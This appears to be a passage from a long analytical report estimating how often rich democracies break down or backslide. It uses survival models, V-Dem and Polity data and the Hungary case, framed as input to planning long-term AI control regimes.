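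In 1940 Germany invaded Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France, five of the twelve survivors. It also invaded Luxembourg, which the study doesn't list. Polity and the Lexical Index both count all six as breakdowns, though the Lexical Index dates the Dutch one to 1939. If invasions count, the twelve old democracies had five failures rather than none in about 260 country-years, or nearly 2 percent a year. France's breakdown was partly domestic, because a French government at Vichy replaced the republic after the defeat. Przeworski and Limongi put a question mark beside France in their list.

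Cases of foreign conquest should be left out of an estimate of how often old democracies collapse from within, but a designer of AI controls should include them wherever an invader could take over a working system. Wealth and a long democratic history do little to stop a foreign army, so it makes sense to estimate the risk of invasion separately, from a country's neighbors, defenses and alliances, and then add it to the risk of internal breakdown. The risk of invasion would be tiny for the United States, but for a small democracy beside a hostile great power it could exceed the risk of internal breakdown.

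### What a count of zero can show

A count of zero failures puts an upper limit on the hazard but doesn't show that the hazard is zero. Suppose the annual hazard is *h* in every country-year and outcomes are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *N* country-years is then (1 − *h*)^*N*, which is very close to *e*^(−*hN*) when *h* is small. The 95 percent upper bound is the hazard at which the chance of seeing no failures is 5 percent. Setting *e*^(−*hN*) equal to 0.05 gives *hN* ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/*N*.

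With no breakdowns in 1,000 country-years, the upper bound on the risk is 0.3 percent a year, or about 9 percent over 30 years. For the 736 country-years above Argentina's line, the bound is 0.41 percent a year, or about 12 percent over 30 years. The twelve old democracies between the wars provide only about 250 country-years before the invasions. Their record is impressive given what they went through, but it alone can't rule out a risk of 1.2 percent a year.

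The bound is a worst case that fits the data, and the true hazard may be far lower. A clean record over 736 country-years would occur about 48 percent of the time with a hazard of 0.1 percent, and 93 percent of the time with a hazard of 0.01 percent. A count of zero therefore gives only weak grounds for choosing between two hazards that differ tenfold. A single failure would raise the bound from about 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*.

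The formula wrongly treats 736 country-years as separate tests. Swiss democracy faced nearly the same conditions in 1961 as in 1960, with the same constitution and most of the same politicians, so surviving the second year adds little evidence about how it would cope with different conditions. Countries may also differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured. With 32 countries and no failures, we can't rule out that about one rich democracy in eleven is of a type that would fail within a couple of decades. A particular country's hazard could then be high even if the average is low.

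Democracies' risks are also linked, because a depression, a world war or a fashionable ideology can threaten many of them at once, as German armies did in 1940. In a hypothetical case, rich democracies are safe in most decades, but an occasional bad decade destroys a quarter of them. The years from 1950 to 1990 contain only four decades, and seeing no bad one among them is quite likely even if bad decades are common. The 95 percent upper bound on the frequency of bad decades is about one in two, so the average hazard could be as high as 1.4 percent a year, more than three times the simple bound. The size of the shock is invented, but the example shows how little can be learned about rare shared disasters from four calm decades.

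### Doubts about the reference class

Przeworski and Limongi set their threshold exactly at the income of the richest democracy that had failed. A threshold chosen that way will always have zero failures above it, whether or not wealth protects democracy. If they had chosen a round $6,000 in advance, they would have found one failure in 740 country-years (an observed hazard of 0.14 percent a year), and the 95 percent upper bound would have been 0.64 percent a year instead of 0.41. A threshold of $5,000 gives two failures in 853 country-years (0.23 percent a year), and one of $4,000 gives four in 960 (0.42 percent a year).

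Breakdown becomes less common as income rises, wherever the line is drawn, so the link between wealth and survival is solid. The finding of exactly zero breakdowns above the line is less certain, because the line was set at the most extreme failure so far. Treisman's ceilings have the same weakness. A fairer test is to fix a line and then see what happens in new cases. Argentina's line has now had more than three decades of new cases, and breakdowns above it have been rare but have still happened.

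Before 1950, hardly any democracies were both old and rich by modern standards. Przeworski and Limongi doubt that many countries had incomes above $4,000 before the Second World War. By their rough estimates, even Canada had only about $3,800 in 1920. The old democracies that went through the crises of the 1930s were therefore not rich by these standards, and the world hasn't had a comparable crisis since rich democracies became common.

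There are still few old democracies. Przeworski told Gultasli that at least 13 countries have been democracies for 100 consecutive years. Their first hundred years can't be used to estimate how often democracies break down, because these countries are on the list only because they survived those years. Counting them would give 1,300 country-years without a failure, and an upper bound of 0.23 percent a year, whatever the true rate was. A proper count has to include every democracy that reaches a chosen age and follow each one from then on.

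Most of the record also comes from a single international order. Since 1950 the United States has led the main alliance of rich democracies, protecting many of them from invasion and giving their politicians reasons to stay democratic. If that helped them survive, their record partly reflects American support. It would then be a poor guide for the United States, which had no stronger democracy to protect it, and for its allies if that support ended. The 32 rich democracies would also share a weakness, because one change in Washington could raise the risk of breakdown in all of them.

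Some scholars think a better theory would have revealed a risk that the counts missed. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical theories of democratic stability would have shown the risk of backsliding in the West, particularly in the United States. Mounk (2022), in *The Danger is Real*, accuses Brownlee and Miao of reviving a long-dead consensus without seriously examining current trends. These criticisms don't change the historical count, but they raise doubts about how far it applies to countries whose checks are already weakening.

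Przeworski and Treisman, whose counts are reassuring, don't apply them mechanically to the United States. Przeworski sees no worldwide crisis of democracy, but he told Gultasli that American democracy is "truly in danger" and that the threat is largely unique to that country. Treisman told Gultasli in *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test* that it was too early to know whether American democracy would defeat the challenge it faced or erode gradually over the long term.

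## Predicting breakdown from income, age and shocks

A simple count assigns the same risk to every country in the reference class, so a democracy just above an income cutoff looks as safe as one three times richer. A survival model uses the same historical record to estimate each country's risk of breakdown in each year from features such as income, age and recent growth. It can estimate the risk for the United States even though no democracy so rich and old has broken down, but that estimate depends on assumptions about how risk changes at incomes and ages beyond those of past breakdowns.

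### How a survival model works

The model tracks each country from the year it becomes a democracy until the democracy breaks down or the data end. Democracies that never break down are included because each year they survive is evidence of a low hazard. A computer searches for the formula that makes the observed breakdowns and survivals most likely.

Treisman used a Weibull model, in which the hazard can rise or fall smoothly with time. A common way to write it is:

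*h*(*t*) = *p* × *t*^(*p* − 1) × *e*^(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *t* is the number of years since the clock started, the *x*'s are the country's features, and the computer estimates *p*, *a* and the *b*'s. The hazard stays constant over time if *p* is 1, falls if *p* is below 1, and rises if *p* is above 1. If *p* is 0.5, for example, the hazard in year 25 is a fifth of the hazard in year 1, and in year 100 it is a tenth.

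The features are in an exponent, so each one multiplies the hazard. Raising *x*₁ by one unit multiplies the hazard by *e*^*b*₁, called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.9 means the hazard is 10 percent lower for each extra unit, and a ratio of 1.2 means it is 20 percent higher.

Treisman's model uses the natural logarithm of income per head, so a one-unit increase means an income about 2.72 times as high. With Polity's threshold for democracy, the hazard ratio for that increase is 0.54. Doubling income raises the logarithm by 0.69, which multiplies the hazard by 0.54^0.69, or about 0.65. A democracy twice as rich as another, and otherwise alike, therefore has about a 35 percent lower risk of breakdown each year.

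That effect is modest, since a country with eight times the income of another, such as $40,000 against $5,000, still has 28 percent of its risk. Brownlee and Miao's survival estimates imply a much steeper drop, of about 90 percent between $10,000 and $20,000. One possible reason for the difference is that in Treisman's model, rich countries' age and high democracy scores account for part of their safety.

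### How well the forecasts have done

Treisman fitted the model to five definitions of failure, using between 1,592 and 4,148 country-years. Besides income, the basic version includes growth, years of democracy, earlier breakdowns, presidential government, the country's own democracy score and how democratic its neighbors are. It also controls for the end of the Cold War and for how fast democracies were growing compared with autocracies. These results come from the 2021 draft. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023), the published version, still describes the probability of a US breakdown as "extremely low", but calls fear of a global slide into autocracy "premature" rather than "exaggerated".

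Treisman tested the model on later years by fitting it to V-Dem data up to 2017 and listing the 20 electoral democracies and the 20 liberal democracies most at risk. The first list included four of the seven electoral democracies that broke down in 2019 or 2020, and the second included all four liberal democracies that lost that status. An earlier machine-learning forecast by Morgan, Beger and Glynn, which used about 450 variables, identified three of the seven and three of the four.

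But forty countries are more than two-fifths of the world's democracies, so chance alone would have put about five of the eleven failures on the two lists, compared with the eight that Treisman caught. He also built his model after the failures had happened, whereas Morgan and colleagues published theirs beforehand.

Another test measures how well a model ranks countries. Its score is the chance that a country whose democracy is about to fail has a higher estimated hazard than one whose democracy is about to survive, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For the last five years of each dataset, Treisman's models scored between 0.84 and 1.0. These scores are high, but they don't measure whether the hazards are the right size, because the ranking would be the same if every estimate were ten times too low.

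Comparing the predicted number of breakdowns with the actual number tests whether a model's hazards are the right size. Treisman fitted a simpler model to data up to 1999, using only income and state capacity (a government's ability to tax and administer). He then added up the hazards it predicted for every democracy from 2000 to 2018.

| Dataset | Predicted breakdowns | Actual breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
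| Polity | 22 | 22 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 |
| Freedom House ("free" status) | 24 | 22 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 |

Treisman concludes that most recent failures were "baked in", because the democracies created after the Cold War were poorer and worse administered than older ones. Three of the four datasets fit that explanation well, but with V-Dem's data the model missed more than half of the failures. Adding growth, democracy scores, years of democracy and earlier breakdowns raised the number of failures it predicted from 19 to 46, but also made the Polity and Lexical Index models predict too many.

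Even a perfectly predicted total is weak evidence about rich democracies. Suppose there were 30 of them and their true hazard was 0.2 percent a year instead of an estimated 0.02 percent. The expected number of failures over those 19 years would rise by only about one, too few to notice in a total of 22. The test also used each later year's actual income, which a forecaster in 1999 couldn't have known.

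### Four estimates for the United States

Treisman's basic models give these yearly risks for the United States, using the latest data he had.

| Failure counted | Estimated yearly risk | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| Falls below Polity's line for democracy | 0.0004 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Stops being a democracy in V-Dem | 0.0007 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Loses Freedom House's "free" rating | 0.006 | 1 in 170 |
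| Fails in the Lexical Index | 0.0000002 | 1 in 5 million |

The highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because a "free" rating is easier to lose than democracy itself. But losing democracy in V-Dem and failing in the Lexical Index are similar events, and those two estimates still differ by a factor of 3,500.

The Lexical Index figure is too small to believe. In that model, doubling a country's years of democracy would cut its risk more than a billionfold. Years of democracy probably nearly duplicate what the model's clock already measures. Fitting the model can then give both measures enormous effects in opposite directions, which cancel out for typical democracies but not for one that the index dates back 219 years.

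The Polity and V-Dem figures are more plausible, but they also go well beyond what the record of rich democracies can show. The absence of breakdowns above Argentina's 1975 income rules out only hazards above about 0.41 percent a year. Treisman's Polity estimate is a tenth of that. It relies on the assumption that risk, which fell with income and age among countries that did fail, keeps falling along the same curve. Hardly any data exist at the highest incomes and ages to check this.

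Treisman calculated how bad an economic crisis would have to be to give the United States the risk of breakdown that Chile faced in 1972, before its coup. In the Polity model, Chile's hazard was 234 times that of the US, and each percentage point of lost growth raises the hazard by about 9 percent. Raising the US hazard to Chile's level would therefore take a drop in growth of some 65 percentage points, which means an economy shrinking by about 62 percent in a year. The estimated effect of growth comes mostly from ordinary booms and recessions, and nobody knows whether it would hold in a collapse on that scale.

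Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously and uses them mainly for comparison. In the Polity model, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to lose its democracy as the United States was in 2018. The ratio drops to 62 without the predictors that made no clear difference, and it was 78 in an earlier article he wrote for Good Authority. The lowest hazard at which any democracy had failed was 0.0021, in Greece in 1949, about five times the US figure. The United States looked much safer than these countries in every version, though its absolute risk is uncertain.

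The estimates can also change quickly. In the V-Dem model, a fall of 0.10 on the Electoral Democracy Index, the size of the US decline in 2025, multiplies the hazard by about 3.6. That alone would raise the US estimate from 0.07 to roughly 0.25 percent a year.

### Does age protect against elected leaders?

In the Polity model, age seems to matter more than income. Doubling a country's years of democracy cuts the hazard of breakdown by about 83 percent, although anything from 35 to 96 percent would fit the data.

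Age may protect democracies mainly against coups. In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) looked for an age after which a democracy's risk drops sharply and stays low. He found one for coups but none for takeovers by incumbents. In *The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014), a summary for general readers, he puts the drop at about 20 years, when the yearly risk falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. He describes coups as a danger mainly to young democracies, and too much executive power as a threat at any age.

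Svolik's data contain only 27 incumbent takeovers, compared with 55 coups, so he could easily have missed a moderate decline in takeover risk. Treisman also modeled takeovers and coups separately. The table gives his hazard ratios for Polity breakdowns and marks those that chance could explain as "unclear".

| Predictor | Coups | Incumbent takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Income (per log unit) | 0.45 | 0.56 |
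| Years of democracy (per log unit) | 0.017 | 0.086 |
| One more point of growth | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Each earlier breakdown | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| One more point on the neighbors' average Polity score | 0.86 | 0.98 (unclear) |
| Presidential government | 1.8 (unclear) | 1.6 (unclear) |

Here age protects against both coups and incumbent takeovers, though more strongly against coups. In the Freedom House data, longer experience of democracy is also associated with fewer incumbent takeovers, while the Lexical Index results are unclear. But Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, found no sign that older democracies were less likely to erode under elected leaders, with or without the United States in the sample.

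The risk of breakdown may also fall with age because fragile democracies fail early, even if no democracy grows stronger. If half of all new democracies are fragile, with a 5 percent chance of breaking down each year, and half are sturdy, with a 0.1 percent chance, the average risk starts at 2.55 percent a year. After 40 years most of the fragile ones have failed, and the average among survivors is about 0.7 percent, though no country has become safer. An old democracy in this example is still less likely to break down than a new one, but its age wouldn't protect it if a new kind of threat made sturdy countries fragile.

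Relying on the full age effect would be unwise for a country where a coup is unlikely and the main danger is an elected leader. Two centuries of democracy probably help, but there is much too little evidence to say that they help ten times as much as twenty years do.

### Growth, earlier breakdowns, neighbors and presidents

Economic growth is the most consistent predictor of breakdown. Higher growth lowers the hazard in all five of Treisman's basic models, and Svolik also found that stagnating economies face more coups and more takeovers. Lowering growth by ten percentage points, the difference between a good year and a severe depression, multiplies the Polity hazard by about 2.3. Growth is useful for forecasting next year's risk but less useful for a 30-year forecast, which has to average over good and bad years because nobody can say when depressions will come.

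Earlier breakdowns greatly raise the risk in the Polity and V-Dem models, perhaps because they give later plotters an example to copy. The Freedom House and Lexical Index models show almost no effect. Democratic neighbors seem to protect against coups but not much against takeovers by incumbents.

Critics of presidential systems argue that they make it easier for an executive to subvert democracy. Svolik found that takeovers tend to happen in new democracies with presidential constitutions or rich natural resources. Treisman's ratios for presidential systems are above one for takeovers in all three datasets he split by route, but none is statistically clear. If the Polity ratio of 1.6 is right, a presidential system has a 60 percent higher takeover risk than an otherwise similar parliamentary one. That would matter for a young democracy, but it would add little to a risk as low as 1 in 2,500.

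### Polarization, public support and elite norms

Many people who worry about American democracy point to threats that Treisman's model leaves out. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists four: polarization, conflict over who belongs in the political community, high and rising inequality, and leaders who expand their own powers. Inequality is the only one of these in any of Treisman's models, and it appears only in the larger ones.

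Treisman omitted polarization because he could find no reliable measure covering enough countries and years. V-Dem asks its experts about it, but an expert who knows that a country fell into civil war will tend to remember the years before as polarized. The V-Dem scores also barely match the few surveys that measure dislike between rival parties' supporters, and by those scores the United States in 2020 was more polarized than Germany in 1932 or Spain in 1935.

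Rau and Stokes used the V-Dem scores anyway and found that polarization strongly predicted erosion. The result held with a second measure, but both that measure and the indicators they used to identify erosion also came from V-Dem. If experts who think a country is in trouble rate it worse on everything, polarization will appear to predict erosion even if it has no effect. The link is plausible, but these data probably exaggerate it.

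Public support is an older explanation for why democracies survive. In *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?*, Claassen (2019) combined 1,390 opinion surveys into yearly estimates of support for democracy in 135 countries. Democracy tended to do better afterward where support was higher, and the link was more robust for the survival of existing democracies than for the creation of new ones. According to Treisman, the results imply that a large, lasting fall in support would eventually lower a country's Liberal Democracy Index score by 0.08 to 0.12.

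When Treisman reran the analysis by type of government, the effect was strong in electoral democracies but almost exactly zero in liberal ones. In four of the five liberal democracies that declined most between 2000 and 2017 (Poland, Hungary, Spain and the United States), support for democracy tended to rise as its quality fell. The fifth was Greece, where Treisman thinks the apparent fall in support came from merging polls by different organizations.

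Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, raised a more basic problem with Claassen's analysis, which treated its estimates of support as exact despite their margins of error. When Tai and colleagues included that uncertainty, the effect of support was no longer statistically clear, and it moved closer to zero when they added a third more survey data.

These results are a good reason to leave public support out of a forecast. Public opinion could still matter, because the surveys mostly measure whether people like democracy. They don't measure whether people would vote against their own party to protect it, and that willingness matters more when an elected leader is the threat.

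Data on politicians' norms are even scarcer. The most systematic study Treisman found, by Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán, rated the main political actors in 20 Latin American countries from 1945 to 2005. Democracies broke down more often when those actors were less committed to democracy, while income made no difference. But when Treisman excluded Argentina and Uruguay, the effect of norms disappeared and higher income protected against breakdown.

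This is weaker evidence for the protective effect of income than it looks, because Argentina and Uruguay had the best-known breakdowns at fairly high incomes, and removing them was bound to make wealthy democracies look safer. Treisman's stronger point is that before each of the five breakdowns in those countries, one of the main actors was a radical military that favored dictatorship. Four of the five ended in a coup. These cases give little guidance on what happens when party politicians stop respecting the rules but the army stays out of politics.

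### Inequality: two studies, two answers

Rau and Stokes found that inequality was one of the strongest predictors of erosion, even in rich and old democracies. Treisman found no link between inequality and breakdown, and in most of his estimates unequal countries had fewer breakdowns.

Rau and Stokes studied 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. They counted a country as eroding if an elected leader's actions had weakened both the institutions that check the executive, such as courts, and the means voters and civil society use to check it, such as a free press. They found 23 periods of erosion, which lasted nine years on average. Their main measure of inequality was the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits, scaled from 0 (complete equality) to 100 (one person has all the income). At Sweden's level of 26.4, the predicted chance that a country was eroding in a given year was 4 percent.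 At the US level of 38.4 it was 8.4 percent, and for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, it was 31 percent.

These percentages count an eroding country again in every year of its decline, so they aren't annual hazards. If a typical decline lasts nine years, 8.4 percent implies that a new decline begins in roughly 0.9 percent of years. That rate is still more than ten times Treisman's estimate of US breakdown risk in V-Dem's data.

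The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Inequality could help elect leaders who attack the courts without making those leaders more likely to end democracy. Rau and Stokes argue that inequality breeds resentment and distrust of institutions, which such leaders exploit. Their sample can hardly be used to study breakdown, because it excludes democracies that fell to coups and includes only one country, Venezuela, that ended as an autocracy. In the 2023 talk summarized by Stanford University, Treisman also separated the two outcomes, calling an erosion in the quality of US democracy "still quite plausible" despite the low odds of breakdown.

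Timing probably matters too, because Treisman's models with inequality also need data on state capacity and oil that end around 2014, and Rau and Stokes report that stopping in 2015 would remove 36 percent of their observations of erosion. Treisman's model for loss of liberal-democracy status, the outcome closest to erosion, would be the most useful comparison, but it had too few cases to produce an estimate with inequality included. How each study measures inequality matters less, because Treisman also tried incomes after tax and still found nothing.

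Estimates of how often elected leaders weaken the checks on their power should account for inequality. For AI controls, this weakening is an earlier danger than outright breakdown. The evidence doesn't justify raising the estimated risk of outright breakdown in an unequal country.

Rau and Stokes also found a strong trend over time. With inequality and income held constant, the odds that a country was eroding rose by about 20 percent a year. They read this as leaders learning from one another, but anything else that grew over the same period would produce the same pattern. If the trend continued for 30 years, the odds would rise more than 200-fold, which is implausible. But leaving the trend out of a model means treating the recent rise as irrelevant to the future. Treisman told Gultasli that no indicator can reliably show, while events are unfolding, whether a change is a lasting trend or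 part of a cycle.

### Does income itself keep democracies alive?

Rich countries may have stable democracies for reasons largely unrelated to income. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared argued that events long ago set some countries on a path toward both prosperity and democracy, and others toward neither. To remove these lasting differences, they used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. If income supports democracy, countries should become more democratic as they grow richer, but the strong link between income and democracy disappeared in this comparison. In a 2009 follow-up, they looked separately at moves into and out of democracy and found no effect of income on either.

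This is a serious objection to any claim that growth makes a democracy safer. But the method is of little use for countries such as Canada, where democracy never failed. Comparing Canada with itself over time would show rising income and no change in democracy, whether or not wealth helped prevent a breakdown.

Other researchers have looked for outside causes of economic change that should affect democracy only through the economy. Treisman cites such work by Boix, and by Brückner and Ciccone, as confirming that development and growth, respectively, are related to democracy. Brückner and Ciccone used rainfall in Africa and found that droughts made democratic reform more likely, so their study is mostly about how autocracies change. Rau and Stokes's evidence is more relevant. When they compared each country with itself over time, higher income went with less erosion, but the link was weak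 or absent in most of their other models.

Treisman's results leave it uncertain whether income itself protects democracy. When he added state capacity, inequality and oil to the Polity model, the income ratio rose from 0.54 to 1.23 and was no longer statistically significant. The sample also shrank by over two-fifths, but the main problem is that rich countries almost always have capable governments, so the data can't separate the effects of the two. Wealth or a competent civil service may protect democracy, or both may result from an earlier cause.

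Forecasting breakdown doesn't require settling this question. Insurers charge young drivers more without knowing exactly why they crash, and those prices stay accurate as long as young drivers keep behaving as they have. Similarly, if a country's history produced both its wealth and its democratic habits, its wealth is still a good sign that it has those habits.

The forecast fails when a country has a high income but lacks whatever makes rich democracies stable. A country that becomes rich from a sudden oil boom has the income of a stable democracy without the history. A rich country whose government severely weakens its civil service stays rich but may lose what protected its democracy. Some scholars think income protects democracy because educated, well-connected citizens can monitor leaders and resist power grabs, and that protection would weaken if AI let governments rule without those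 citizens' cooperation.

Income and age also change slowly, so only the country's democracy score can quickly reflect an attack on the courts. But Treisman's V-Dem model of breakdown uses the Electoral Democracy Index, which leaves out the courts, so its estimate of the risk could stay low until the damage reached elections or civil liberties.

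## How often backsliding in a rich democracy ends in breakdown

A survival model gives the risk of breakdown as one number, but when elected leaders end a democracy, they usually do it in steps. An illiberal leader wins office and begins to weaken democracy, the decline ends in breakdown, and the new autocracy lasts. A rich democracy may be well protected at one step and exposed at another. Estimating each step separately also makes the risk easier to update, because once a country has started to decline, its remaining risk depends only on the later steps.

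### From the first decline to breakdown

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) used V-Dem's rule for episodes to measure how often democracies start to decline and how often those declines end in breakdown. Between 1900 and 2019, democracies that weren't already declining began to decline 96 times in 4,374 country-years, or 2.2 percent a year. By the end of 2019, 84 of those declines had ended, 65 of them (77 percent) in breakdown. Multiplying the two rates gives a breakdown risk of about 1.7 percent a year across democracies of all incomes and ages.

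Declines have become more common. Of the 96 declines, 59 began after 1992, a period that contains roughly half of the country-years. That puts the recent rate near 2.7 percent per country-year. The share of declines that ended in breakdown was almost the same before and after 1992.

The chance that an illiberal leader wins office is harder to estimate, because observers often agree that a leader is illiberal only after he or she has begun attacking the courts. The political scientist Kurt Weyland instead studied populist leaders already in power. Of 30 such leaders in Europe and the Americas, six (20 percent) destroyed democracy, according to Brownlee and Miao's summary in *Why Democracies Survive*. That rate covers the whole path from taking office to breakdown, in countries of varied income. In *Why US Democracy Trumps Populism*, Weyland argues that party polarization may even have limited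 the danger from Donald Trump, because Democrats rejected him. If so, polarization could help populists win power but then make it harder for them to keep it.

Boese and colleagues found that richer democracies were less likely to begin declining, but income made no clear difference to whether a decline ended in breakdown. Strong courts and long experience of democracy helped prevent both decline and breakdown. Democratic neighbors helped only after a decline had begun, and strong legislatures had no clear effect on either.

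This finding is less alarming for a rich country already in decline than it sounds. It comes from only 352 country-years of decline, and it compares countries with equally strong courts and equally long democratic experience. Rich democracies usually have more of both, so they could be safer at this stage even if income itself adds no protection.

Wealth doesn't stop backsliding from starting. In *Democratic Backsliding, Resilience, and Resistance*, Riedl and colleagues (2024) found backsliding in nearly 40 countries since 1990, half of which had incomes above the level that scholars once considered safe. We can't get a rate from this count without knowing how many other democracies above that level didn't backslide. But an income threshold based on past breakdowns is a poor guide to where backsliding will begin.

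### Why one count gives 54 percent and another 27

In 2025, V-Dem found 44 countries becoming less democratic, 28 of which had been democracies when the decline began. Democracy had already broken down in 15 of those 28 (54 percent). Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. Brownlee and Miao reach the opposite conclusion, finding that only eight of the 30 democracies that backslid between 2000 and 2019 (27 percent) broke down.

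V-Dem's 54 percent covers only declines that were still under way. Democracies that recover leave the list, as South Korea and Mauritius did in the 2026 report, and omitting them makes breakdown look too common. But the list also includes declines too recent to have an outcome. Of the 13 countries that were still democracies, eight had joined the list that year or the year before. Excluding those eight gives 15 breakdowns in 20 declines, or 75 percent. The list also misses some breakdowns, because countries such as Türkiye leave it once their autocracies stabilize.

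Counting only declines with a known outcome avoids these problems. In the V-Dem Institute's 2025 policy brief *U-turns*, 41 of the 49 such declines between 1994 and 2023 (84 percent) ended in breakdown. That rate is well above 54 percent, so the focus on ongoing declines can't explain why Brownlee and Miao's rate is so low.

Much of the gap comes from sudden breakdowns. When soldiers overthrow a healthy democracy, its V-Dem score collapses, and V-Dem counts this as a decline that ended in breakdown. Brownlee and Miao count a country as a backslider only if its score fell substantially before the breakdown. They list another 20 breakdowns without earlier backsliding, more than half of them takeovers by elected leaders. Adding these to their 30 backsliders gives 28 breakdowns in 50 cases, or 56 percent, almost the same as V-Dem's figure.

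The two rates therefore measure different things. Brownlee and Miao's is more useful for a country in slow, visible decline, but it counts every democracy that hadn't broken down by 2019 as a survivor, even if it was still declining. Mounk objected that this assumes the survival it is supposed to prove, and named Brazil, Hungary, India, the Philippines, Poland and the United States among the countries whose survival was in doubt.

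Later events support both sides. Voters in Brazil and Poland removed the leaders responsible for the decline, as Brownlee and Miao expected. But V-Dem rated Hungary, India and the Philippines as autocracies at the end of 2025. Counting those three as breakdowns raises Brownlee and Miao's rate to 11 in 30, or 37 percent.

Brownlee and Miao think party competition explains why so many backsliding democracies survive. An elected leader who wants to rule indefinitely has to keep beating rival parties, and former allies may resist a move to one-party rule. In Ecuador, for example, President Rafael Correa seemed to be building a personal autocracy in 2013. By 2017 he had given up on re-election and backed a successor, who undid much of Correa's work.

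Bermeo (2022), in *Questioning Backsliding*, suspects that party competition protects democracy much less if a leader rewrites the election laws before the next vote, or if the opposition splits. She also doubts that wealth still protects democracy as it once did, given deindustrialization, insecure work and the concentration of wealth. She warns that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion, citing a study in which five indicators of backsliding had an average correlation of only 0.33.

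In *The Value of “Tyrannophobia”*, Ginsburg (2022) thinks Brownlee and Miao don't distinguish clearly enough between backsliding and breakdown. Ginsburg also argues that some fear of tyranny is useful because it keeps people watchful. If that is right, past survival rates partly reflect the efforts of alarmed people and would be a poor guide to what happens when everyone relaxes.

Hyde and Saunders (2022), in *Follow the Leader*, accept that rich democracies still don't break down, but argue that leaders can do them serious damage short of that. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *A Quiet Consensus*, replied that their critics mostly agreed with them that wealthy democracies endure. That is fair about breakdown, but it doesn't answer the argument about damage short of it.

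### Counting only rich democracies

The high V-Dem rates partly reflect how many democracies were already close to the 0.5 threshold for democracy on the Electoral Democracy Index when they began to decline. A country that starts at 0.58 falls below the threshold if it loses 0.10, the minimum decline that counts as an episode, so any episode there will almost always lead to breakdown. A country that starts at 0.88 would have to lose 0.38 to reach the same threshold.

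Decline also ends in breakdown much more often in new democracies than in settled ones. Of the 28 democracies in V-Dem's 2025 count, 14 had begun to decline soon after a period of democratization, and ten of those had broken down (71 percent). The other 14 had been fairly stable before their decline, and five of them had broken down (36 percent).

The rate is lower still among richer countries. V-Dem found declines in the United Kingdom, the United States and seven members of the European Union (Croatia, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia). Only Hungary had become an autocracy by the end of 2025, so one of the nine declines, or 11 percent, ended in breakdown.

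That figure is probably too low, because seven of the nine declines began in 2020 or later and may not be over. Of the two older ones, in Hungary and Croatia, one has already ended in breakdown. Nine cases is also a small sample. Even if all nine declines were over and the true chance of breakdown were 43 percent, we would see at most one breakdown about 5 percent of the time.

The breakdown rate is higher among democratic declines in fairly rich countries whose outcome is known. Democracy broke down in Hungary and Turkey, but survived one decline in Poland and two in South Korea. That is two breakdowns in five declines, or 40 percent, though these are well-known cases rather than a complete list. A range of 10 to 40 percent therefore seems reasonable for a rich democracy that has begun to decline.

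The yearly risk of breakdown also depends on how often such declines begin. Rau and Stokes's results imply that one starts in roughly 0.9 percent of years in a country as unequal as the United States. Multiplying that by 10 to 40 percent gives a breakdown risk of about 0.1 to 0.4 percent a year.

| Step | All democracies | Rich democracies |
|---|---|---|
| A decline begins | 2.2% a year | About 0.9% a year |
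| The decline ends in breakdown | 77% of finished declines | Perhaps 10–40% |
| Both together | 1.7% a year | About 0.1–0.4% a year |

The range for rich democracies is rough because Rau and Stokes define erosion differently from V-Dem. It is above Treisman's estimate of 0.07 percent a year for the United States, and just within the 0.41 percent limit implied by the absence of breakdowns in democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975. An estimate near 0.1 percent fits the evidence from all three methods fairly well, but 0.4 percent is hard to rule out.

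These yearly rates apply to a rich democracy that isn't yet declining. Once a decline has begun, the relevant figure is the 10 to 40 percent chance that it will end in breakdown, spread over the years the decline lasts. If V-Dem is right that the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy are already in decline, the yearly rates would understate their risk.

### Hungary: sixteen years and a lost election

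V-Dem rated Hungary a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010. Orbán's government gradually removed the checks on its power, restricted the press and interfered with elections. By 2025 Hungary's Liberal Democracy Index score was 0.45 below its 2009 level, the largest fall among the 44 countries then in decline. V-Dem has rated Hungary an electoral autocracy since 2018.

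Brownlee rejected that label in an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Jason Brownlee Believes We Underestimate Democratic Resilience* (2022). He reserves "autocracy" for countries where one faction rules and can keep itself in power. He said Fidesz had tilted elections in its favor, but an economic downturn or a change in the political mood could still remove it. Mounk, writing the same year, thought it far from certain that the opposition could still win power through free and fair elections.

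Orbán lost the election of April 2026, which shows that Brownlee was right about Fidesz's weakness. Some commentators, including Ross Douthat and Tyler Cowen, concluded that Hungary must have been a democracy after all, but *Democracy's Revival in Hungary*, an essay published after the vote, calls this "bunk". An incumbent can lose an unfair election, so the result can't show that earlier elections were fair. In Zambia, for example, the opposition defeated President Edgar Lungu in 2021, when his authoritarian rule had seemed secure.

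For AI controls, how long Orbán ruled matters more than how his government is classified. A 30-year control regime that began in 2010 would have spent more than half its term under him, including about eight years when V-Dem considered Hungary an autocracy. Voters could still remove him at the end, but anyone harmed by misuse of the controls would have waited a long time for help.

It is too early to know how far Hungary will recover. V-Dem's latest ratings stop at the end of 2025, before the election. The V-Dem Institute wrote in 2025 that no democracy had broken down and then returned to its earlier level after declining for more than a decade, with the possible exception of Bolivia. It called such a recovery "close to impossible". Hungary would be an exception if it regained its earlier score.

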